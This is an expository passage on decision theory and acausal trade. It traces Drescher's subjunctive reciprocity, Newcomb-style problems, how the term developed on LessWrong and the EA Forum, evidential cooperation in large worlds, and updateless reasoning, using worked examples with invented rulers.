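Leslie thinks that psychologists could find out how strong these correlations are. They would have to measure how much people's choices statistically depend on each other, because people can behave very much alike without giving each other any reason to cooperate. Suppose that 95% of people vote, each independently of the rest. Any two of them will do the same thing about 90% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Yet each person is 95% likely to vote whether or not the other does, so the dependence between them is zero, and Lewis's measure of reliability is exactly 50%.

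### A choice about the past

Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) is about how to live with the idea that the universe is a machine. Clark (2006), reviewing the book, explains that in Drescher's universe every past and future event is fixed in space-time. Drescher therefore has to explain how anyone can choose anything.

In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagines a simulated creature with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The program settles in advance that the creature will go right, but the creature goes right because it works out what would happen if it went left, and prefers the fruit. Drescher thinks choosing consists of this kind of computation. Objecting that the creature made no choice because the outcome was predetermined is like objecting that a computer never added a list of numbers because the total was predetermined.

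The creature never goes left, so it has to reason about something that doesn't happen. Drescher uses the term "would be-if" for the relation between an act and what would be true if one performed it. He thinks this relation, which need not be causal, is the one that matters for choice.

Drescher's example is raising his right hand. If the universe is deterministic, then its state a billion years ago either was or was not one from which the laws of physics lead to him raising that hand now. Suppose he wishes, on a whim, that it was. He can get his wish by raising his hand. This neither changes the past nor causes anything in it, but if he kept his hand down, the past state would have been of the other kind. In Drescher's view, someone who refuses to raise his hand because the past is unalterable makes the same mistake as a fatalist who sees no point in avoiding a cliff because the future,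 in a deterministic universe, is unalterable too.

Drescher goes further here than Leslie, who denies that a smoker can ensure anything about his twin's genes. Drescher claims to have a choice about the past state even though that state causes his hand to go up. The claim seems harmless partly because he describes the state only by what it leads to. Claiming a choice about where some star was a billion years ago would sound much stranger, even if the star would have been somewhere else in a history of the universe that ended with his hand down.

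### When both boxes are transparent

Drescher applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If you take only the opaque box, the world was already such that you would, so the predictor, who examined the world, has put a million dollars inside. Drescher also describes a stranger version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates what you would do on seeing a million dollars in the larger box, and puts the million there only if you take that box alone in the simulation. You arrive, see the million, and must decide whether to also take the thousand dollars in the smaller box.

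Drescher says you should leave it. If you took both boxes, the simulation would have shown you doing so and the larger box would be empty, even though you can see that it is full. He concedes that this is too counter-intuitive to defend properly in a short talk. But he points out that people who accept his answer fare better, because those who reject it never find the million in the larger box.

The philosopher Schwarz points out that EDT does not support Drescher here. An evidential agent can see into the transparent boxes, so leaving the thousand dollars behind would tell her nothing more about what is in them, and she takes both boxes. Drescher calls his theory a modified evidentialism, and this case shows that the modification is large. His answer is closer to that of Wei Dai's updateless agent, who pays up after losing the coin toss.

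Other people reach this answer too. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of those who wanted to take one box agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent.

### The person I help and the person who helps me

In Drescher's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. A lone defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. The players care only about the money, can find the correct answer, and know this about each other. At this point Drescher's argument for cooperating is much like Hofstadter's.

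Drescher argues only for ideal players, but his payoffs would let much less reliable ones cooperate. If m is again the chance of a match, cooperating is better when

99m > 100(1 − m) + m, which is to say, when m > 100/198, or about 0.505.

He acknowledges that real people are rarely in such symmetrical positions, and he goes beyond Hofstadter by arguing that the person I help need not be the person who helps me. My choice about whether to help you may match someone else's choice about whether to help me.

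Suppose Ivo's planet runs out of stone. He still wants gardens, but he can no longer do anything for Mara. He can cast bells for a third ruler, Oona, who wants them, and Oona can build towers. In a year, each ruler can make either one of the things they want themselves or three of the things the next ruler wants. If they all make what they want themselves, the universe gains one garden, one bell and one tower. If each helps the next, it gains three of each.

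Mara can expect nothing from Ivo, but by planting gardens for him, she treats him as she would like Oona to treat her. The stakes are the same as before, so she should plant the gardens if the dependence between her choice and Oona's is greater than one third, even if Oona never hears about them. Drescher calls this kind of link *subjunctive reciprocity*. I should help because, if I were to help, others in my position would help too, though I would not cause them to.

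This eases the problem of unequal partners. Ivo doesn't have to be in Mara's position, as long as someone else is in the same position toward her as she is toward him. A rich ruler could have a reason to help a poor one who can never repay her, if a still richer ruler faces the same choice about whether to help her. The richest ruler of all would have no such reason, unless she was unsure whether she was the richest. The same pattern could apply to a chain of generations, each helping the next.

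Drescher goes further and thinks the argument works even when I already know that others have helped me. Suppose a driver broke down last winter and got home because a stranger stopped. Tonight she passes someone else in trouble. Driving on will not undo last winter's help. By Drescher's reasoning she should still stop, because if people like her were to drive on, the stranger would have driven on too, even though he did in fact stop.

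He compares this to the transparent boxes, and it is just as hard to accept. An evidential agent who does not know whether others will help her can agree that her own choice is some evidence about theirs. Once she knows that they have helped, her choice is no further evidence about whether they did. She then has no evidential reason to stop for the driver, although she might have had one before anybody stopped for her.

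The argument also doesn't specify which choices match. Suppose Mara learns that Ivo never helps anyone. She could plant gardens for him anyway, hoping that Oona will also help whoever she can. Or she could refuse, hoping that Oona helps only those who, like Mara, are willing to help other helpers. Refusing would take less work, and both rules treat like cases alike. Drescher's talk gives no way to choose between them.

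### The Golden Rule and Kant

Drescher says this begins to sound like the Golden Rule, or like Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. He contrasts two questions a person might ask before acting. "What's in it for me?" is about what the act will cause. "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" can also be about my own interests, if the way others treat me matches the way I treat them.

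Drescher and Kant give very different reasons for the rule. For Kant, a moral duty binds us whatever we want. In Drescher's argument, Mara should help Ivo because she wants towers, and if she wanted nothing that anyone else could provide, she would have no reason to help. Clark sees this as an advantage, because Drescher needs to assume only a physical universe and agents with goals.

Drescher suggests that natural selection gave us minds that respond to the link between a means and an end whether or not the link is causal. In a passage from the book, quoted in the LessWrong essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, he compares the urge to take one box with the urge to be kind. People can feel either urge even when they act against it.

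The essay uses a similar idea to explain why parents make sacrifices for their children. A commenter offered the simpler explanation that parents care about their children. Similarly, most people keep their promises because they dislike breaking them, and ordinary decision theory can account for such preferences. The essay grants that both kinds of explanation fit the same behaviour. If so, our moral feelings are weak evidence for Drescher's view.

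### Lewis's reply

Lewis understood how good a replica could be and still recommended defecting, because he accepted the dominance argument. Leslie calls this conclusion deplorable because prisoner's dilemmas are so common in real life. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

Drescher has a better response. People who take both boxes often complain that Newcomb's problem punishes them for being rational, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. But unlike the student, the agent knows the marking scheme before she chooses. Drescher finds it suspicious that a supposedly rational person should know this, ignore it, and then complain about the result.

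Lewis's side can reply that the examiner has finished marking by the time she chooses. It would have been better to be the sort of person who takes one box, but she can't get the million now by taking one. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a prisoner called Twinky and her clone, who will serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. He thinks they will confess if they are rational, and would get out sooner if they were not. On this view, the extra four years are bad luck and don't show that either prisoner made a mistake.

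Even refuting the dominance argument might not end the dispute. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle behind the standard case for two-boxing. They still recommend taking both boxes, but for a reason based on how rational choice is connected to getting the most actual value.

Repetition may also explain some of the appeal of Leslie's stories, since he has faced the professor's boxes twenty thousand times before. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* defends taking one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it is played only once. Leslie could reply that the earlier rounds only show how good the predictor is, and that he would still take one box if he knew this round was the last.

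### Causation, correlation or something in between

The Bayesian Investor blog's review of *Good and Real* (2009) accepts most of Drescher's conclusions but not his way of reaching them. Drescher needs a subjunctive relation that is stronger than correlation and weaker than causation. The reviewer can't see why we should treat it as more than a correlation unless it is causation. He prefers to say that taking one box causes the money to be there, in an unfamiliar sense of "cause".

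Two examples give some reason to want a relation that falls between correlation and causation. The smoker and his twin show that a correlation can be a poor guide to action, and Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators show that two things can match reliably without either influencing the other. But these examples show only what the relation would have to do. Drescher admits that he has no precise theory of it, and offers test cases that a successful theory should get right.

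Not everyone shares Drescher's intuitions about the test cases. Schwarz discusses the opposite intuition, that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same if you had chosen differently. Someone who has this intuition will reject the raised-hand example, on which much of Drescher's argument rests.

### Opponents who look for an advantage

Contributors to LessWrong raised another difficulty in 2009. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor tries to make the contents of the box match the agent's choice. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no predictor, only another player who would gain by defecting while the agent cooperates. Once both players expect to cooperate, each can gain a dollar by finding a difference between them that would make it safe to defect. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, also denies that the two problems are the same.

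One reply on the forum was that looking for a way to defect might count as defecting, at least with some probability. If I start looking, I should expect my opponent to be looking too. This argument works well for exact copies. With a stranger, it assumes that the two players think alike, which is the point in question, since one might give up the search before the other.

Drescher acknowledges that his argument assumes everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows that the others are. He hopes that a weaker version of the "would be-if" relation holds between people of limited rationality and is strong enough to justify cooperating, but he knows of no entirely satisfactory treatment of the question.

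Leslie has no method for working out how much Oona's choice would differ if Mara's did, so his degrees of quasi-causation do not fill this gap, even when the required match is only 0.505. If both rulers reasoned perfectly, Mara could find Oona's answer by working out her own, but if they both make mistakes, she has to know whether they would make the same ones. Drescher ended his talk by saying that a more rigorous theory might be coming from Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, some of them at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI.

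## How acausal trade became a named idea in rationalist and effective-altruist writing

LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, opened in 2009. Yudkowsky and others argued there over the theory Drescher had hoped for. People on the forum gave acausal trade its name, and writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, later took it up. Neither group has settled on one definition.

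### Strangers with different goals

In September 2008, on the blog from which LessWrong grew, Yudkowsky complained that readers of the usual prisoner's dilemma feel some sympathy for the other prisoner, and so don't really want to defect. In his "true prisoner's dilemma", a human who wants to save lives plays against a machine that wants only paperclips. Hofstadter's players had all wanted dollars, but these two want different things, as Mara and Ivo do, and neither cares what the other wants.

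Yudkowsky was also working on what he called timeless decision theory, but had published very little of it. In August 2009 Wei Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that it seemed unlikely to appear soon, so he would combine the forum's ideas with some of his own. He also asked why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-prepared reader could rebuild the theory. Under the theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out.

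Drescher also joined the discussion. His book contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees that the large box is empty, and he argues that the agent should still leave the thousand dollars behind. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, had since devised the coin-toss problem in which Dai's updateless agent pays $100 after losing. Drescher thought Nesov's problem made the point more clearly than his own. He told the forum that formalism was not his strength and that he was pleased others were making progress on similar problems.

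The word "trade" entered these discussions in 2009, when contributors considered whether two possible worlds could trade with each other even if only one of them turned out to be real. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Mara or Ivo will ever exist. Mara wants towers and Ivo wants gardens, but each can make three of what the other wants and only one of what they want themselves. If whoever exists makes what they want themselves, Mara can expect half a tower on average. If whoever exists makes what the other would have wanted, she can expect one and a half, because there is an even chance that Ivo exists and builds three. The same goes for Ivo and his gardens, so before the toss the second policy is better for both. But if the coin favours Mara, she then has to plant gardens for Ivo, who will never exist.

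One reader objected that nobody can benefit Ivo in a world that doesn't contain him. The proposer replied that people do care about worlds they aren't in. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if everyone else would be tortured after their death. This is true, but the world after someone's death is real, and we need a further argument to show that Mara should care about a world that the coin ruled out.

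Another contributor suggested that if agents in all possible worlds can trade, perhaps every sufficiently intelligent and reflective agent should adopt the same set of preferences, a compromise between what all of them want. A similar idea came up in *A question about acausal trade* (2012), where someone who had discussed the subject at a LessWrong meetup in Seattle asked what was wrong with the argument that all artificial intelligences that trade acausally would act as if they had the same goals.

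### The name and the wiki article

The earliest post on LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* page with the phrase in its title is "AI-Box Experiment—The Acausal Trade Argument", posted by a user called XiXiDu on 8 July 2011. (In the AI-box experiment, one person plays an artificial intelligence and tries to persuade another to let it out of confinement.) This is the earliest use found, but probably not the first, since XiXiDu put the phrase in the title without explaining it, which suggests that some readers were expected to know it.

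The phrase "acausal trade" may well have been used in 2010. In July of that year, a user called Roko posted an argument about future artificial intelligences, now known as Roko's basilisk, which other users promptly rejected, according to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. People have since described his post as being about acausal trade, but those descriptions don't show when the phrase came into use.

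Joshua Fox wrote the entry *Acausal trade* for LessWrong's wiki (Fox, 2012), and other editors then revised it. *Acausal trade*, in the version LessWrong reprinted in 2020, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The agents may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists.

The editors trace the idea through Hofstadter to Drescher. They write that Drescher's approach relies on the agents being identical or at least similar, and that acausal trade "goes one step beyond this". The agents don't need to be alike, have the same goals, or know whether the other exists. Each cooperates because it expects the other to predict what it will do.

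The step is smaller than it sounds, because the editors count knowing that two agents have similar minds as one way for one to predict the other, so similarity can still lead to a trade. They also write that an agent's own choice is strong evidence of what the other will do. A follower of EDT could say the same about two agents who never try to predict each other. The article therefore mixes two explanations of why Mara should expect Ivo to help, one based on prediction and one based on correlation, and later writers have tended to develop one or the other.

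The article was slow to find readers. The person who asked about shared goals in June 2012, three months after Fox's article, had looked for a good introduction to acausal trade without finding one. When LessWrong's staff imported the old wiki in 2020, they found a number of good articles that most of them had never read, and reprinted this one to draw attention to it. One reader called it confusing and "full of dubious assertions", but acknowledged that they might simply not understand it, and hoped to overhaul it after finishing a dissertation. Nobody seems to have done so. The body of the article, last edited in June 2025, differs from the 2020 reprint by only a few words.

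### Attempts to clarify the idea

In March 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a related term in *Counterfactual trade*. A commenter then distinguished two ways to understand it. The partners might be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, or an agent might act as though it were trading with an imaginary partner because this is a manageable way to trade with real people who do the same. Another reader said this made no sense because games inside one's own head have nothing to do with trading with anybody, acausally or otherwise.

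The researcher Stuart Armstrong posted about barriers to acausal trade in 2015, and returned to the subject in 2017 because he felt he had never really understood it. LessWrong lists eight posts in the resulting series, from May and June of that year. Armstrong imagined agents in separate rooms, none of them sure which others exist, who can each give up something they want in order to benefit agents elsewhere. He had expected subtle theoretical problems, but concluded that most of the difficulties were practical, such as working out which other agents there are.

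Armstrong reached this conclusion partly by excluding deals that agents would have made before they existed. He argued that people owe nothing to goals they might have had but don't. Mara and Ivo's coin toss, the example that helped bring the word "trade" into the discussion in 2009, is such a deal, so it falls outside his 2017 model. He also excluded these deals because, if every possible agent joined in, they would all end up serving one combined set of goals, much as the 2009 contributor had suggested.

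Two years later, in *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) widened the term in another direction. He wrote that acausal trade happens when two agents reach a deal although they can't interact causally. His example was a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, in the next room or the next universe. Fox and his co-editors had introduced acausal trade as something that goes beyond cooperation between similar agents, but the agents in Armstrong's example were identical. Armstrong nevertheless regarded the terminology as well established. He added the word "fully" only for cases like the next universe, where the two agents will not interact even after they have chosen.

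### Four versions of one sentence

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, has an entry of its own. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* consists of a single sentence and a short reading list, and its editors have rewritten the sentence three times. All four versions call acausal trade a speculative form of cooperation. They differ on who is cooperating and how:

| Date | Editor | The cooperating agents |
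|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Aaron Gertler | can predict each other's decisions accurately enough |
| March 2021 | MichaelA | cannot communicate with or affect each other, but can predict each other's decisions accurately enough to cooperate |
| March 2022 | Pablo | cannot affect or communicate with each other, but can predict each other's decisions accurately enough to act in ways that benefit one another |
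| March 2023 | Pablo | cannot affect or communicate with each other, but can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it |

Gertler's version would also cover two shopkeepers who have traded for years and know each other's habits. Three months after the entry was created, MichaelA added the most distinctive feature of acausal trade, that the agents "cannot causally communicate or affect each other". According to the editor's note in the EA Forum's revision history, the change was meant to distinguish acausal trade from causal trade, in which the parties may also be good at predicting each other.

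The 2023 change altered the definition's meaning, though it looks like a matter of style. Its editor was borrowing from the LessWrong article, which he found clearer. Earlier versions required each agent to predict the other's decisions, but the new one requires it only to predict what the other wants. Mara could be certain that Ivo wants gardens without knowing whether he will build her any towers. Read literally, the current sentence would also cover two generous rulers who each built what the other wanted without expecting anything back, which would be hard to call a trade.

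The two entries also aren't independent evidence of what the term means. The present wording of the EA Forum's entry comes from the LessWrong article, which is the only item it lists under "further reading".

### From single deals to shared norms

Eleven days before that last revision, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on artificial intelligence, tried to turn attention away from acausal trade. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) begins with what he calls the usual story. Two civilisations simulate each other, and each simulation contains a simulation of the civilisation running it, and so on. Through these simulations, they agree that one will make beautiful paperclips because the other values them, and the other will look after animals in return.

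Critch accepts that such civilisations could have something to offer each other, but thinks the story is misleading. He argues that writing a proof about another civilisation would take far less computation than simulating it, and that a civilisation would do better to produce what many others value than to look for one partner at a time. Beyond exchanging goods, civilisations could agree on norms, including norms about which trades to refuse. He thinks human moral philosophy has long been working toward such norms, very approximately. His leading candidate is respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home without their consent.

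Critch used "acausal trade" only for the one-to-one deals in the usual story, so his main claim, that agreement about norms matters more than trade, depends partly on how he defines trade. Other writers might also call it acausal trade when a large network of agents all serve one another's values. Critch also chose not to argue at length that boundaries are especially important, so readers have to judge that claim largely by how plausible they find his examples. The post has nevertheless received more votes than any other on LessWrong's list.

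Readers disagreed about how new Critch's idea was. One had reached similar conclusions through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Another wondered whether Critch's idea and ECL were exactly the same, and contrasted both with "classic acausal trade", in which agents with no natural connection simulate each other to create one. This reader wanted to keep the word "trade" for a kind of exchange that Critch considered inefficient.

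### How multiverse-wide superrationality became ECL

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) goes back to Caspar Oesterheld's August 2017 paper, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He argued that in a large enough universe we have reason to help distant agents with other values, because helping them is evidence that similar reasoners are helping us. He called this "multiverse-wide superrationality", borrowing the second word from Hofstadter.

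The change of name is hard to date exactly, but the *Overview* (2017) from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale, gives some idea. It is a reading list that its compilers have kept extending. It includes Johannes Treutlein's "Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality" from 2018, nothing from 2019 to 2022, and then his "Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds" from 2023. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden (2023) began a series of posts by telling readers that the idea had first appeared under the older name.

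The new name describes Oesterheld's argument better. The argument requires a great many distant agents, but a single universe could contain enough of them if it were sufficiently large, so "multiverse" was unnecessary. "Evidential" also refers to the fact that one party's choice is evidence about another's, whereas "superrationality" might suggest that all parties must be in the same position. But the new name may lead people to think that ECL is only for followers of EDT. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, in the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), decline to say which decision theory is best.

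The standard descriptions of acausal trade and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) seem to conflict. Fox and his co-editors stress that trading partners need not be similar, while the EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* starts from the idea that a large universe probably contains many agents "very similar to oneself". The conflict is partly verbal, because agents can reason alike and want different things, and Oesterheld was interested in such partners. Both forums file ECL under acausal trade, although neither its old name nor its new one contains the word "trade". Of the six posts listed under the EA Forum's entry on acausal trade, three belong to Nguyen and Aldred's 2024 introduction to ECL.

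The main part of that introduction, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (artificial general intelligences), still recommended Oesterheld's paper as the best resource on the subject seven years after he wrote it.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

People are still asking what acausal trade is. In September 2025 Aram Ebtekar asked on LessWrong for help understanding how acausal trades across a multiverse are supposed to work, and got 26 comments. A month later Jim Buhler argued on the same site that ECL shouldn't change which causes people think most important. In April 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman proposed, in the language of ordinary economics, that each universe should produce the goods in which it has a comparative advantage. Mara and Ivo do this when she plants gardens and he builds towers.

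Others use the term for cases in which the parties do a lot of observing. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, on LessWrong by May 2026, suggests that a civilisation might simulate worlds like ours to learn who will hold power in them and whether those people want to trade. In the discussion, one participant counted simulation-based trade as acausal trade, even though followers of CDT could engage in it. Another thought the post might be describing "mundane trade" carried out by very elaborate means.

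A third participant doubted whether anyone could be sure yet that acausal trade is "even a thing", since nobody has a decision theory without serious flaws to derive it from. The first participant answered that one needn't solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. But hardly anyone disputes that murder is wrong, while philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than half a century. Someone can reasonably think acausal trade likely without a complete decision theory, but it isn't obvious to everyone before they start theorising.

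The Center on Long-Term Risk, the organisation most closely associated with ECL, now says in its *Overview* that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities". It gives no reason, and a research group may drop a subject without losing faith in it. In the copy of the list that gives authors and titles, the only item from 2025 is a podcast interview with Oesterheld.

### How little of it has passed peer review

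That copy of the list has 23 items, including blog posts, talks, summaries and papers that their authors or employers published, and it names no journal for any of them. Oesterheld did speak about the idea at an academic conference on utilitarianism in Karlsruhe in 2018, but an invitation to speak involves much less scrutiny than peer review.

The lack of peer review probably helps explain why the vocabulary is so loose. A referee would have asked Armstrong whether a game against one's own copy is a trade, or asked the EA Forum's editors whether they meant predicting what another agent will decide or what it wants. Forum readers can raise the same objections, but the text can stay unchanged for years. The lack of review doesn't make the arguments wrong, and some of the posts have drawn long, critical public discussions.

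Fox's article describes "Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification", by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the first academic paper to rely on the concept of acausal trade. The article's reading list also includes Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium", from the journal *Games and Economic Behavior*, and Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium", from *Theory and Decision*. Critch published related results in a logic journal in 2019. The papers by Tennenholtz, Oesterheld and Critch give precise conditions under which code-reading programs like Howard's MIRROR cooperate. Mara's situation is different because she has no copy of Ivo's code.

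## The prediction view: each party acts on what it expects the other to do

Without Ivo's code, Mara can still try to predict what he will do, and on the prediction view this can be enough for a trade. Ivo does not have to think as she does, as long as each of them can tell how the other thinks. A parent can predict which biscuit a two-year-old will grab without reasoning like a two-year-old. The child can't predict the parent nearly as well, so they would make poor partners for a trade without contact.

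In their LessWrong wiki article setting out this view, Fox and his co-editors compare each agent to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. That problem stipulates that the predictor is good, but Mara has to convince herself, by reasoning alone, that she is dealing with a good predictor.

### From a possible partner to a policy

Mara first asks whether anyone like Ivo exists. Fox and his co-editors give two reasons an agent might think that such others exist. People know that there are others with needs and minds like their own, including many they have never heard of. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human's, might infer that others exist because intelligence is useful for almost any goal.

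If she isn't sure that Ivo exists, the expected benefit of his help shrinks in proportion to e, the chance that he does. Planting gardens is then worthwhile if e times the dependence is greater than one third. With a dependence of 0.6, she should plant only if she thinks the chance that he exists is above about 56%. The editors suggest that an agent do favours for several possible partners, with more effort for those more likely to exist.

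She also has to work out what these partners want, which looks harder. A reader of *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a March 2026 LessWrong post, objected that possible civilisations vastly outnumber the atoms in the visible universe, that hardly any of them would care about a given thing, and that perhaps half of those would want the opposite. Another reader compared this to a familiar problem with Pascal's wager, that many possible gods might reward different faiths. If as many rulers hate gardens as love them, Mara does no good on balance by planting some.

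This objection is strong against trading on arbitrary tastes like Ivo's, but weaker against wants that arise for a reason. Evolution would give few creatures a liking for injury, so Mara could reasonably guess that most distant beings would rather avoid it. Fox and his co-editors concede that when agents have complicated aims, one may be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing. They also require the two sides to be close enough in power that the weaker one can offer something worthwhile.

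The editors think people already have concerns like Ivo's concern for gardens on a planet that might not exist. News that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact in a distant country can upset us even if other reports claim the artefact never existed.

Mara then has to predict whether Ivo would help her if she helped him. LessWrong's editors list several ways she might do this. She might know how his mind works, or know that it works much like hers. She might simulate him, or predict his behaviour by analysis. The least demanding method requires her to know only what he wants, that he is good at getting it, and that resources would help him get it. They argue that two such agents will both cooperate, because if one could do best by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up worse off.

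This last argument is Hofstadter's again. It assumes that two capable agents will reach the same conclusion, which is a kind of similarity, and it faces the same symmetry objection. If Mara has no better argument, the prediction view does not go very far beyond superrationality.

A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?*, raised a related doubt. Two agents with unrelated goals have no obvious reason to think they are similar enough to cooperate. If they can check up on each other instead, calling their reasoning acausal is misleading. Mara therefore needs a way to predict a stranger's actions without resembling or observing him. She could try to predict them from general facts, such as how minds tend to evolve, but she would then learn about rulers in general rather than about Ivo.

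Suppose she overcomes these obstacles and concludes that Ivo would build towers provided she plants gardens. She then adopts the matching policy of planting gardens for anyone who would return the favor.

### What "conditional" means when no signal arrives

When a buyer says "I'll pay if you deliver", he means that he will look for the parcel and then pay. Ivo can never look. His condition concerns his own forecast: he builds towers if he predicts that Mara plants gardens. This is what she can expect from three policies he might have, if his forecasts are accurate:

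| Ivo's policy | Towers if Mara plants gardens | Towers if she raises her own |
|---|---|---|
| Always build towers | 3 | 4 |
| Never build towers | 0 | 1 |
| Build towers if he predicts that she plants gardens | 3 | 1 |

Only the last policy gives her a reason to plant. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* gives an example where this is easy to miss. A student of history learns of a lost civilisation that wanted apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. She puts an apple in one of those places, trusting that a descendant of that civilisation survives and will donate.

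One commenter pointed out that we naturally imagine the descendant checking for the apple, in which case the apple causes the donation. If he doesn't check, he donates because he thinks she probably put an apple there, and he will donate even if she didn't. She therefore has a reason to leave the apple only if his belief about what she did somehow depends on what she actually did.

Ivo never hears from Mara, so his prediction can depend on her choice only if he starts from facts about her mind that also produce that choice. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse matches the eclipse in a similar way, because the astronomer knows the orbits that cause it. If the moon had been on a different path, the forecast would have been different too. But astronomers have watched the moon for centuries, and Ivo has never observed Mara.

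The forecast has to replace the reputation, retaliation and courts that help hold people to their word in ordinary trade. Other rulers can't shun Mara for breaking her word unless they hear about it. Ivo can't retaliate unless he finds out and can reach her, and no court has power over both of them. Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* contrasts a copy in the next room with one in the next universe. A commenter replied that the prospect of meeting later would dominate the first case, and that this case was therefore mostly not acausal.

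Fox and his co-editors also describe acausal trade as a pair of commitments, in which each agent commits to cooperate and has reason to think that the other is doing the same. Armstrong's technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes "self-confirming linings", or beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that come true if the agents hold them. If Mara and Ivo both believed that their choices would match, they might both help, and they would be right. If both believed that their choices were unrelated, both would keep their labour, and neither would learn of any mistake. Commitments usually influence people who know about them, but Mara and Ivo cannot exchange the open promises that Armstrong's theory uses to establish such beliefs.

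A reader of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* proposed that the parties share a contract in the form of a computation. Each party decides whether to let the computation influence its policy, and the computation then coordinates everyone who has signed up. This would give Mara and Ivo the same thing to think about, but they would still have to arrive at the same contract separately, and the computation would need some way to determine who had signed up.

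Agents who predict each other also face a regress, because Mara has to predict Ivo's prediction of her prediction of him, and so on. If each tried to simulate the other in full, neither would finish. Mathematicians have proposed using proofs to avoid this regress. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If a proof that both cooperate exists, both will find it and cooperate, and the programs can prove that this is so. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and both programs cooperate. Mara and Ivo would need very precise descriptions of each other to prove anything similar.

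### Time and space

Fox and his co-editors illustrate acausal trade with two agents, each trying to maximize a different utility function, which is a numerical measure of how well an outcome serves an agent's aims. Time is the most valuable resource for maximizing one function, T, and space is the most valuable for the other, S. Neither agent knows in advance whether it will run in a place with plenty of time or plenty of space.

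The editors give no figures, so suppose that each agent is equally likely to end up in either kind of place, independently of the other. Each can produce 10 units for itself where its own resource is plentiful and 2 where that resource is scarce. Where time is scarce, space is plentiful, so T's agent could produce 10 units for S there instead of 2 for itself.

If T's agent works only for itself, it produces 10 units half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 6. If both agents serve whichever aim suits the place, T gets 10 units half the time from its own agent and 10 units half the time from the other, an average of 10. T's average under each pair of policies is:

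| | S's agent trades | S's agent serves only itself |
|---|---|---|
| **T's agent trades** | 10 | 5 |
| **T's agent serves only itself** | 11 | 6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. T loses one unit on average by following its trading policy and gains five if the other agent follows its own, so T does better by trading when the dependence exceeds 0.2.

The editors treat the problem as a search, with unlimited computing power, for the LISP program that would give the highest expected value of T. If the environment suits S, T's agent may run S's program. They write that the trade will take place if each agent concludes that the result is best when the other agent has the "trading" feature.

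That condition is too weak. T does better if the other agent trades, whether T's own agent trades (10 instead of 5) or not (11 instead of 6). If we hold the other program fixed during the search, the selfish program beats the trading one by one unit. T's agent needs a reason to think the other agent is more likely to have the trading feature if T's agent has it, and a search for the best program doesn't provide one.

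### Choosing a policy before knowing where one is

Fox and his co-editors call acausal trade a special case of updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's older wiki entry *Updateless decision theory* motivates UDT by contrasting it with CDT. A follower of CDT treats her decision as if nothing had caused it, whereas UDT treats the agent as part of the world. Others can therefore reason about how a UDT agent decides, and she can ask which way of deciding would serve her best across all the situations she might face.

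*Another attempt to explain UDT* illustrates this with someone who wakes up not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. She can act as though there were no fact about which day it is and she were all her copies at once.

In the time and space example, suppose the dependence is 0.3 and T's agent learns that it is in a place with plenty of space. It will certainly lose 2 units by serving S. The other agent's help is still worth 5 on average, because that agent has an even chance of being somewhere with plenty of time. If T's agent reasons from where it now is, trading is worthwhile only if the dependence exceeds 2/5, or 0.4, so it serves itself. An updateless agent serves S, because it also counts the places where it would have lost nothing by following the trading policy and the policy would still have been linked to the other agent's help. The two ways of reasoning lead to different choices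 whenever the dependence is between 0.2 and 0.4.

Armstrong (2017) took a middle position on LessWrong. He agreed that an agent who thinks ahead should commit to paying in Nesov's coin-toss problem, because the commitment is profitable at that point. But an agent who first hears of the problem after losing the toss has nothing to gain by paying. By the same reasoning, T's agent should serve S at a dependence of 0.3 only if it considered the matter before learning where it was.

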